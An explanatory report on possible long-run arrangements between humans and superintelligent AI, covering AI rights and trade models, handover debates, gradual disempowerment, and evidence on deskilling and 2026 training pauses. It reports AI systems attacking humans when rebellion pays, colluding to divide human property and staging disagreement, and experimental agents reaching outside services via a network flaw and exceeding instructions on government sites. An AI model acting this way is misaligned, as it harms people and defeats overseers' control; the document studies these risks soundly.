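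An obvious remedy is to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example with a law that forbids owners to delete them but still lets owners make them work. Salib and Goldstein assign a payoff of 1,500 to an obedient AI under such a law and 3,500 to the humans who exploit it. The AI would get only 1,000 from a fight, and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone. The AI therefore obeys without being aligned, because rebelling would leave it worse off.

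This peace is fragile. If the reward for a one-sided attack had been 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would still have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. They would then keep less than 2,999, so they would be better off leaving the AI alone, which would give it a reason to attack. Even with the original numbers, humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and let it pursue its own goals, it would gain most by attacking them. It also has little reason to trust a promise that costs humans money every day, particularly if it is getting stronger and they might want to strike before it is too late.

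### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Humans and AI systems still couldn't rely on a contract never to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another bargain the next day.

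In the model, each of these bargains is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep making them, whereas an attack happens once. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, just over the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. If both sides expect to trade for at least that long, each does best by staying peaceful as long as the other does.

Mutual attack also remains stable, since a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If the two sides expect 2,000 rounds of trade, worth 6,000 to each, trading is better for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to trade too. That threshold rises to about 91 per cent with 1,700 rounds and falls to about 4 per cent with 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI is still weak and people could just take what it produces, because that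 would be a convincing sign that people mean to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade prevents violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. However, all of this evidence concerns people of roughly equal ability. Nobody has studied trade with a partner that could soon do everything better and more cheaply by itself.

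The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that later gains are worth as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more rounds. But more rounds may not be enough if every round has the same chance, p, of being the last, perhaps because a war or a new invention could end trade. The expected value of all future trade is then 3/p, which is above 5,000 only if p is below 0.06 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, trade is worth 3,000, and extra rounds can't raise the total. If a round takes a month, the 0.06 per cent limit is about 0.7 per cent a year. Lasting peace therefore depends on trade being very secure already, or becoming more secure over time.

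The model also assumes that an attacker finishes with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned. An AI that had made 6,000 from 2,000 rounds of trade would therefore end up with less by attacking. A real attacker would probably keep the computers it had bought, so it would only need to compare the attack with future trade. If it expected people to have nothing useful to offer after another 1,000 rounds, it would expect to gain 3,000 from trade and 5,000 from an attack. Humans who expected this would have a reason to attack first.

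### When human work is worth almost nothing

At first people would have land, minerals and computers to sell, but they could sell those only once. After that, trade would depend on their work. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to become better than people at every task it values, but they think people could still find jobs because of comparative advantage. If a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, doing them would cost her $500 in lost work, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose main goal is to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it can use all its computing power to find primes.

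This arrangement works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of advanced chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need those chips. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. They hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips instead.

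Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI could build and run a robot to do a job for a dollar a day, it wouldn't pay a person two dollars. Trade can also benefit both sides but be worth too little to keep one of them from attacking. If people's work became a tenth as valuable, so that each round of trade was worth 0.3 instead of 3, it would take 16,667 rounds to match the reward for attacking.

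The other reason for peace is that war destroys resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it expects 76 per cent from a war and humans expect 4 per cent. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but humans would then prefer even 5 per cent to fighting. Peace could therefore last while the human share of the world's resources shrank almost to nothing.

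An AI that could win a conflict easily and with few losses, and had no use for human work, would have neither reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights wouldn't help in that case. They argue that even some superintelligent systems would be weak enough to have something to lose. That is plausible for the first ones, but much less so for systems that have been improving for a thousand years.

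They therefore want to keep AI from becoming that strong. They would deny it the right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, and would punish it for buying weapons or political influence. The law might even forbid it to get better at some of the jobs that people do best. People could also prepare to destroy the world's production of advanced chips if AI attacked them, which would hurt AI more than it hurt them. These rules make the arrangement look more like a partial ban on superintelligence than free trade, and somebody would have to enforce them for as long as AI could become stronger.

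Salib and Goldstein hope that the danger would be limited to an early period, after which people and AI would both be so powerful that neither would seriously consider a war, like two superpowers. But even when nuclear powers are at peace, people live with the risk of war every year. Similarly, Lo and Zhao found that AI's reasons to help people can disappear once it no longer needs their help after a disaster.

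It is also unclear whether people could withdraw the rights. Salib and Goldstein think that if AI did something terrifying, people would unite and override the rights. That would be reassuring, but AI systems would know it too, and rights that people can easily cancel give AI systems little reason to trust people. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to their own weights and the computers they need to exist. That would make the promise of rights more credible but leave people with no lawful way to withdraw it.

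*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) recommends a middle course in which rights are balanced against one another and AI systems get due process, as people do under human rights law. It argues that an off-switch would be at least as safe and practical under this system as under one in which AI has no rights. This seems right for a single dangerous system that people can still overpower, but not for all the systems that run the economy, which would be hard to switch off whatever the law allowed.

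According to the summary of the 2025 post-AGI workshop, nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after human-level AI, and the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* attributes the first judgement to Duvenaud. By the third workshop, in May 2026, the organisers were still asking whether any equilibria preserve human values that don't help anyone compete, according to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*.

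### Several systems that check one another

People might not have to restrain AI by themselves if there were several AI systems with different goals. *Against Coercion* argues that the systems would value legal protection from one another as well as from people, and that this would deter any one of them from trying to take over. A system that broke the law to seize human property would alarm every other system that relied on the same law to protect its own.

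But the systems could protect one another without protecting people. Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance between them partly by dividing up Poland, in three partitions between 1772 and 1795, until none of it was left. AI systems could agree to divide up human property in a similar way while keeping their own rights intact. People would be safer if at least one powerful system cared about them, or if they controlled something that any winning alliance needed. The second kind of protection would fade as people's contribution became negligible, as it does in trade.

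There may also be fewer independent systems than there appear to be. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with the same goals might act as one decision-maker. Even separately trained systems may think alike if their developers use similar methods. A society that relied on the systems to disagree would have to keep testing whether they really did, but systems that were secretly cooperating might stage disagreements.

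### Merging with machines

Another way for people to stay useful and powerful is to become more like AI, since someone who can think with the help of a superintelligent system doesn't have to hand over decisions to it. Cyborgs and uploads appear in several of the futures Tegmark describes, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up in the job market.

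If people merge with machines, engineers can keep improving the machine part, but the brain still has to fit inside a skull. If the machine does 99.9 per cent of a merged person's thinking and the brain's share slows everything down, someone who bypasses the brain will have an advantage. Merged people would then face the competition that Carlsmith worries about, in which those who give up more of what they care about do better. Uploading avoids the limits of the skull, but people who edit or copy themselves to win may end up with little in common with the people who chose to merge.

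Merging would also leave open what happens to people who don't merge. A person who refused an implant for religious reasons would live among beings far more capable than any human, and it might matter little to that person that those beings used to be human. Merging could greatly increase the number of people with a share in control, especially if it were cheap and voluntary, but those who declined would still need a guardian, rights or some other protection. It is therefore best seen as an addition to one of the other arrangements.

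### Not building superintelligence

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They work at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building it. They think a forceful enough policy could prevent the catastrophe. Because their argument concerns present methods, it supports a ban until researchers understand much more, but doesn't by itself show that the ban should be permanent.

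In one less complete version, which Beatrice Erkers described at the 2025 workshop, countries agree to limit AI that acts independently but continue to develop AI as a tool. This could deliver many of the benefits, but people would need to keep a clear distinction between tools and agents. For example, a tool that designs a drug becomes close to an agent once it also orders the chemicals and runs the tests.

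The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that waiting even 1,000 years would take up very little of humanity's future. To the usual worry that people might destroy themselves some other way during the delay, it responds that almost all the dangers on that timescale are human-made, and that a world able to organise such a long pause could probably control them too.

That reply is partly convincing. But governments might enforce a pause by watching a few chip factories, which would not stop someone from making a virus in a small laboratory. A long delay would also deprive people alive now of whatever medicine superintelligence might have brought them. The essay mentions freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, though one commenter doubts that the revived person would be the same one.

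### Living well without a share in control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues as it is, people will probably survive and live well but never again have much say in the future. The argument starts with how humans treat animals. People make farm animals suffer because they want something from them, and they let wild species die out when saving them is expensive. A fully developed superintelligence would want nothing from people, so it would have no reason to exploit them. It would also have so many resources that looking after people would take almost none of them.

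The superintelligence would still have to care about people a little. The essay suggests that training on human writing might be enough to produce this concern, and compares it to the way humans would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. If AI systems could also prevent value drift among themselves, their slight concern for people could last indefinitely. People would lose almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies their descendants might otherwise have reached, but they might not notice much difference in daily life.

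One commenter replies that the balance is very fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. Another borrows Yudkowsky's comparison of a superintelligence to a billionaire. Leaving enough sunlight for Earth would take about as small a share of the superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars is of the billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. The author answers that philanthropy is common enough to weaken the comparison, and that humanity as a whole would be much harder to overlook than one stranger. Another commenter points out that people put some effort into preserving endangered species, and that a similar share of AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

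The author also concedes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would count as preserving the future of humanity, so the survival of humanity in general may be little comfort. Much depends on how far the superintelligence cares about people, which nobody can yet measure. If the essay is right about the outcome, though, humans would get through the dangerous period but lose power permanently.

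Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues that even a handover to a benevolent AI would be close to a dystopia. An employee of a big AI company told her that he saw no alternative to rule by a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God", though he didn't want it. She found that people in San Francisco often call such a handover one of the better possibilities. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in that world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent before giving it control.

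Governments could, in principle, answer her point about consent by holding a worldwide referendum, and people might vote for the handover. But the voters would also be deciding for everyone born afterwards, who could never reverse the decision, and it is much less fair to give up their share of power than to give up one's own.

Defenders of a handover can say that most people already have almost no influence over the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that people's decisions can still be their own under a superintelligence, just as they are under the laws of physics. This is true of private decisions, such as whom to marry. But a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, has aims and can change how it treats people. And while one voter in a country of 100 million almost never changes the result of an election, the voters together can remove a government. After a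 complete handover, all of humanity acting together couldn't remove the AI.

*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a smaller example of what people might miss. A friend asked Anthropic's Claude to find a faster way through the video game *Pokémon Blue*, and within a couple of days he had a world record in a game he had never played competitively. The record is real, but it isn't much of an achievement for the friend. People could face the same problem if a superintelligence governed better than they did, and they might be left with elections that decided nothing important.

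In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also dislikes the idea of a handover, but thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover and have nothing better to offer. The lack of a stable alternative is the most serious difficulty for Teslo's position. Obedient systems, trade and a balance between AI systems all leave people some power at the start, but each could turn into a handover as AI became stronger. To keep a share in control permanently, people would need an arrangement that kept working after AI stopped needing them, and nobody has described one convincingly.

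Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, asks what people owe to intelligent machines. He thinks the way people exploit increasingly capable AI disturbingly echoes imperialism and colonialism. He wants alignment to help machines understand what they are, not enslave them, even if they never think as people do. He argues that humanity should also align itself with the machines' needs, and that doing so might give people a good future alongside more capable minds.

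Degroot's case gives people a moral reason to treat AI well, whereas Salib and Goldstein rely only on how AI behaves and what each side stands to gain. The moral reason could matter a lot if AI systems have experiences, because an obedient superintelligence would then be a slave, even if the arrangement worked well for its owners. Some of the arrangements would also be harder to end in that case, since switching off a billion AI minds might be a terrible crime.

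Having an obligation doesn't guarantee that it will be met. Colonial powers had obligations to the people they ruled, often in written treaties, and broke them when it suited them. In a world with superintelligence, people would be the weaker side. Treating AI well might teach it to treat people well in return, and it seems wise to try, but people would have no way to make it do so.

### What the public wants

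Support for a handover seems to be much higher among people who work on AI safety than among the general public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, and calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. In late November, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover, but Williams thinks the writings of Amodei and other company leaders suggest otherwise.

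Whether people want superintelligence built at all is a separate question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI development. They preferred oversight like that for medicines to industry self-regulation. In its headline, the institute said that the public wants regulation "or prohibition" of expert-level and superhuman AI.

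A medicines regulator approves drugs that pass its tests, so people who want similar rules for AI might accept superintelligence once a developer had shown that it was safe, but people who want a prohibition might not accept it at all. The three-quarters figure doesn't show how many Americans hold each view, and American adults are only about 3 per cent of the world's population.

The wording of such poll questions can hide which of the six arrangements people prefer. If a pollster asks whether companies should wait until superintelligence is "safe", one person may take that to mean it won't kill anyone, and another that people will always be able to overrule it. Both could say yes and still disagree about a benevolent guardian that nobody could remove. A more useful poll would ask separately about survival, control and the ability to change course, and whether people would trade one for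 another.

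## Evidence from AI in use: dependence, lost skills and attempts to step back

No AI system in use today is superintelligent, so studies of current AI can show how dependence forms but not how far it would go. People still have good reasons to keep their skills, because AI makes mistakes that somebody has to catch and employers pay for human work, but those reasons would weaken as AI improved. People who cope well without AI in 2026 might therefore not cope in 2060, though a loss of skill that has already begun would be an early warning.

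Such a loss would also make it harder to leave a long-run arrangement that goes badly.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebels or suddenly improves. In their theory, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Even brutal governments of the past eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

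If AI could do the same work better and more cheaply, institutions could gradually stop needing people. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to rivals that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to listen to citizens who paid no taxes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy, though they might still be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford the basics because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

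The main objection is that people would notice what was happening and act together to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people would use to protect themselves would be under pressure too. Voters might ask their government to save human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. The companies would then get weaker rules and grow richer still.

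This reply shows that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Norway's government gets much of its income from oil and gas and still serves its citizens well, though several other oil states treat theirs badly. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so good institutions may survive for a while after a state stops needing people's taxes. However, the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it. Nobody has seen a society that didn't need its people at all, so the theory is hard to test directly.

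*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the separate problem that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If people can interrupt that progress, they may be able to stop disempowerment before it becomes irreversible. Past attempts to step back from AI are therefore relevant, even though they involved much weaker systems than those in the scenarios.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills before AI has fully replaced them. A hospital, for example, won't spend ten years training someone for a job that it expects a machine to take over within five. This part of the theory is easier to test, because researchers can measure skills now.

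### Doctors who work without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that after doctors at four Polish centres began using the software for some patients, they became worse at finding adenomas without it.

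*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, did 1,443 of these colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

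Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients might have been healthier, or the season might have mattered. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they couldn't adjust for those they hadn't. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way.

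A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as they worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after losing it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results were about the same at the end as at the start, so the software had helped them while they used it, but they had neither learned from it nor become worse.

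The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study's best estimate was a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. It also provides only weak evidence about beginners, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures after the software was removed.

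The results may also differ because the Polish doctors still had the software for other patients, while the Norwegians gave it up completely. A doctor used to a machine pointing things out may be less watchful on days without it, but become watchful again once it is gone for good. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that researchers don't yet know whether changes in focus or in where doctors look explain the decline. If they do, the doctors may still have the skill but not be using it.

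### Learning to program with an assistant

The Polish doctors had learned their job before the software arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who had AI while they were still learning. Their trial, which came out of an Anthropic research programme, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

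Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the programmers with the chatbot averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The chatbot didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes conversing with it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think struggling with errors is part of how people learn to deal with them. This is worrying for oversight, because companies increasingly want people to check code that AI has written. Anthropic says it studied the question partly because people will need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes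 settings.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers who had AI, and sorted them by how they used it:

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
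| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. But they did about as well as the people without AI, in about the same time, which suggests that using AI doesn't prevent learning as long as people keep thinking. However, handing everything over to the chatbot was the fastest method, and a busy employer may well reward it.

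The trial lasted about an hour, and participants didn't need to know Trio afterwards, so it can't show whether a gap of this size would persist over years of work or disappear in a week. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. People now often give a whole task to an AI agent and never see most of the code. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to harm learning more than a chatbot does.

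### What people hand over in conversation

Programming skills help people supervise AI, but people also need their own judgement about what they want from it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were giving up this judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

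The study uses "disempowerment" in a narrower sense than humanity losing its ability to decide its future. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. A well-informed prisoner with firm principles would count as empowered in this sense. The study is therefore about whether people still think for themselves, and only indirectly about whether their thoughts have any influence.

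Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked seriously distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending. A few later said they regretted it and that the messages hadn't really been theirs.

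Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. Claude classified 0.048 per cent of conversations as showing signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and 0.018 per cent as showing signs that they had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who takes bad advice may never return to report it.

Among conversations with user feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users also gave conversations with this level of risk a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies train models partly on what people like, so this preference could lead chatbots to do more of people's thinking for them. A company that resisted might lose customers to one that didn't, which is the kind of competition Kulveit and colleagues describe.

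However, people may like these conversations because they sincerely want to defer on some questions. Most patients defer to their surgeon, and few feel they have lost their judgement by doing so. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring and losing a skill aren't always problems. In their example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go wherever they want with GPS, which seems right as long as GPS keeps working.

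### Do chatbots make people think alike?

Even if each conversation is harmless, millions of people who consult the same few AI systems could end up with the same opinions. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and the next chatbots learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench false beliefs without anybody intending it.

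In one mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making slightly inaccurate measurements and telling a chatbot what they currently believe. The chatbot pools these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the chatbot, so they become too confident. The chatbot then learns from their higher confidence and passes it back to them.

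The outcome depends on a simple product:

number of people × the chatbot's trust in each person × each person's trust in the chatbot.

A trust of 0.1 means treating someone else's belief as a tenth as reliable as they claim it is. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, the confidence people take from others multiplies with every exchange while real evidence only adds up, so people settle on a wrong answer and new measurements can't change their minds. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

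The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the answer will be, and the error could be very small. The result also depends heavily on how much weight the chatbot gives a crowd's opinions. If it gave the opinions of a million users only as much weight as one person's, the product would be above 1 only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows, and that independent fact-checking would pull people back towards the truth.

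They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each starting with an opinion from an online debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their opinions. On all four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for young people, the group converged on a view near one end of the range. But the copies were instructed to trust the authority and had no new evidence to consider, whereas real people argue with their friends and read the news.

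The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from about 167,000 people who used a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of ideas in what people wrote about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

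Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't yet know what caused the drops. A new version may have been good at different things, so people used it for different purposes. The variety of people's questions is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Someone who asks fifty questions about one election may be making up their own mind carefully. A company with its own chatbot could run a much better test by randomly assigning users different versions and asking about their opinions several months later.

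### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. A regulator in one country could stop a popular AI product at short notice, although it acted to protect privacy rather than to reduce people's reliance on AI.

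In an early estimate of the effect of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The figure is based on how many programmers published a finished version of a program, which is a rare event. On a typical day, about 2.4 per cent of programmers in the main group did so, and the ban appeared to lower this share by 1.2 percentage points.

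Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Using data on more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, they compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce any output in the first two days, and had more of their proposed changes accepted. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer problems in existing code.

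Beginners did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky point to research from that time in which ChatGPT got 52 per cent of 517 programming questions wrong, and readers missed the mistakes 39 per cent of the time. Assistants are much better now, so losing one would probably do far more harm today.

The ban also tested very little dependence, because ChatGPT was only four months old and programmers could still use similar tools such as GitHub Copilot. Searches for software that gets around internet blocks jumped within days of the ban. A much smaller prohibition also failed when Shen and Tamkin were preparing their trial. About a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to a different group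 of workers and check screen recordings before they could run the experiment properly.

### Two stoppages in 2026

The United States government has shown that it can stop even the most advanced models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. As the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. The company withdrew both models from everyone.

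The stoppage lasted 19 days. Officials worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The government first restored access for some trusted partners, then lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

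Nobody seems to have measured what users lost through the withdrawal as carefully as Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the effects of Italy's ban. The order did not cover Anthropic's less advanced models, and other companies' products were still available, so most customers could switch. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a particular company very quickly, but much weaker evidence that a country could do without advanced AI.

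OpenAI voluntarily paused training from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services. The company resumed once it had moved the training offline. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that OpenAI had also been reviewing cases in which its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites, and that it expects to "hit pause" again.

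The pause covered training, so customers kept the models they already had. The main drawback was presumably delay, and OpenAI has not put a price on it. A figure is available for a related measure, the monitoring that the company introduced after an earlier two-week pause over the summer. This adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune (2026) describes how the monitoring makes pausing routine. The system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff have to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

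These cases count against the idea that nobody can interrupt AI development once it is profitable. But the people who stopped work wanted particular faults fixed, and work resumed when they were satisfied. None of them was trying to reduce society's reliance on AI. Kulveit and colleagues' theory concerns a much harder kind of stopping, in which people want to use less AI even though it works well.

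Competition also limited how far anyone went. Anthropic paused some of its training too (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that although both companies were slowing some of their work, "neither is stopping". In the week of OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. A company loses little of its lead by pausing for 11 days, but it might lose all of it by pausing for several years unless its rivals paused as well.

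### Reliance or lost capacity?

Someone who uses a calculator every day may still be able to do long division after a little practice, which is reversible reliance. Someone who has lost the capacity would have to learn it again, and someone who never learned it hasn't lost a skill. All three would do badly in a surprise test without the calculator, so a single test can't distinguish between them.

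*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) proposes testing people twice without AI, the second time after a delay, and including some problems unlike the ones they practised on. Where possible, researchers should randomly assign who uses AI and how. The paper's own data show why such tests are needed. Students did much better on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI might not have caused the gap.

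To distinguish reliance from lost capacity, researchers would also need to test people before they started using AI, and to keep testing them after taking it away:

| What happens after people lose access to AI | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Their performance falls but recovers within days, without training | They relied on AI but kept the skill |
| They recover with practice, faster than beginners learn | The skill had become rusty |
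| They need as long as beginners do | They had lost the skill |
| Nobody remains who can do the work or teach it | Society had lost the capacity |

None of the existing studies does all of this. The Norwegian trial comes closest, because it tested the same doctors before, during and after they used AI. The Polish study found a decline but didn't follow the doctors after taking the software away, so it doesn't rule out a quick recovery. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers only once, right after the tasks. A second quiz a month later, with a record of how long each group needed to catch up, would show much more about lasting harm.

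Even a perfect study of individuals could miss a loss that happens between generations. Suppose careers last forty years, with equal numbers of people at every stage, and newcomers stop learning how to work without AI. After ten years, a quarter of the profession can't work without it, and after forty years nobody can. No individual has lost a skill, and tests of experienced workers would show no decline until the last of them retired. Researchers would also have to test each year's newcomers and count the people who can still teach the skill.

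A skill is much easier to restore while some of the people who have it are still working. The United States Naval Academy had largely stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars, but brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. It could still find instructors and textbooks. Organisations that rely on AI could measure their dependence by holding drills. A hospital, for instance, could run one department without AI for a week each year and record how long the staff take to return to their usual standard.

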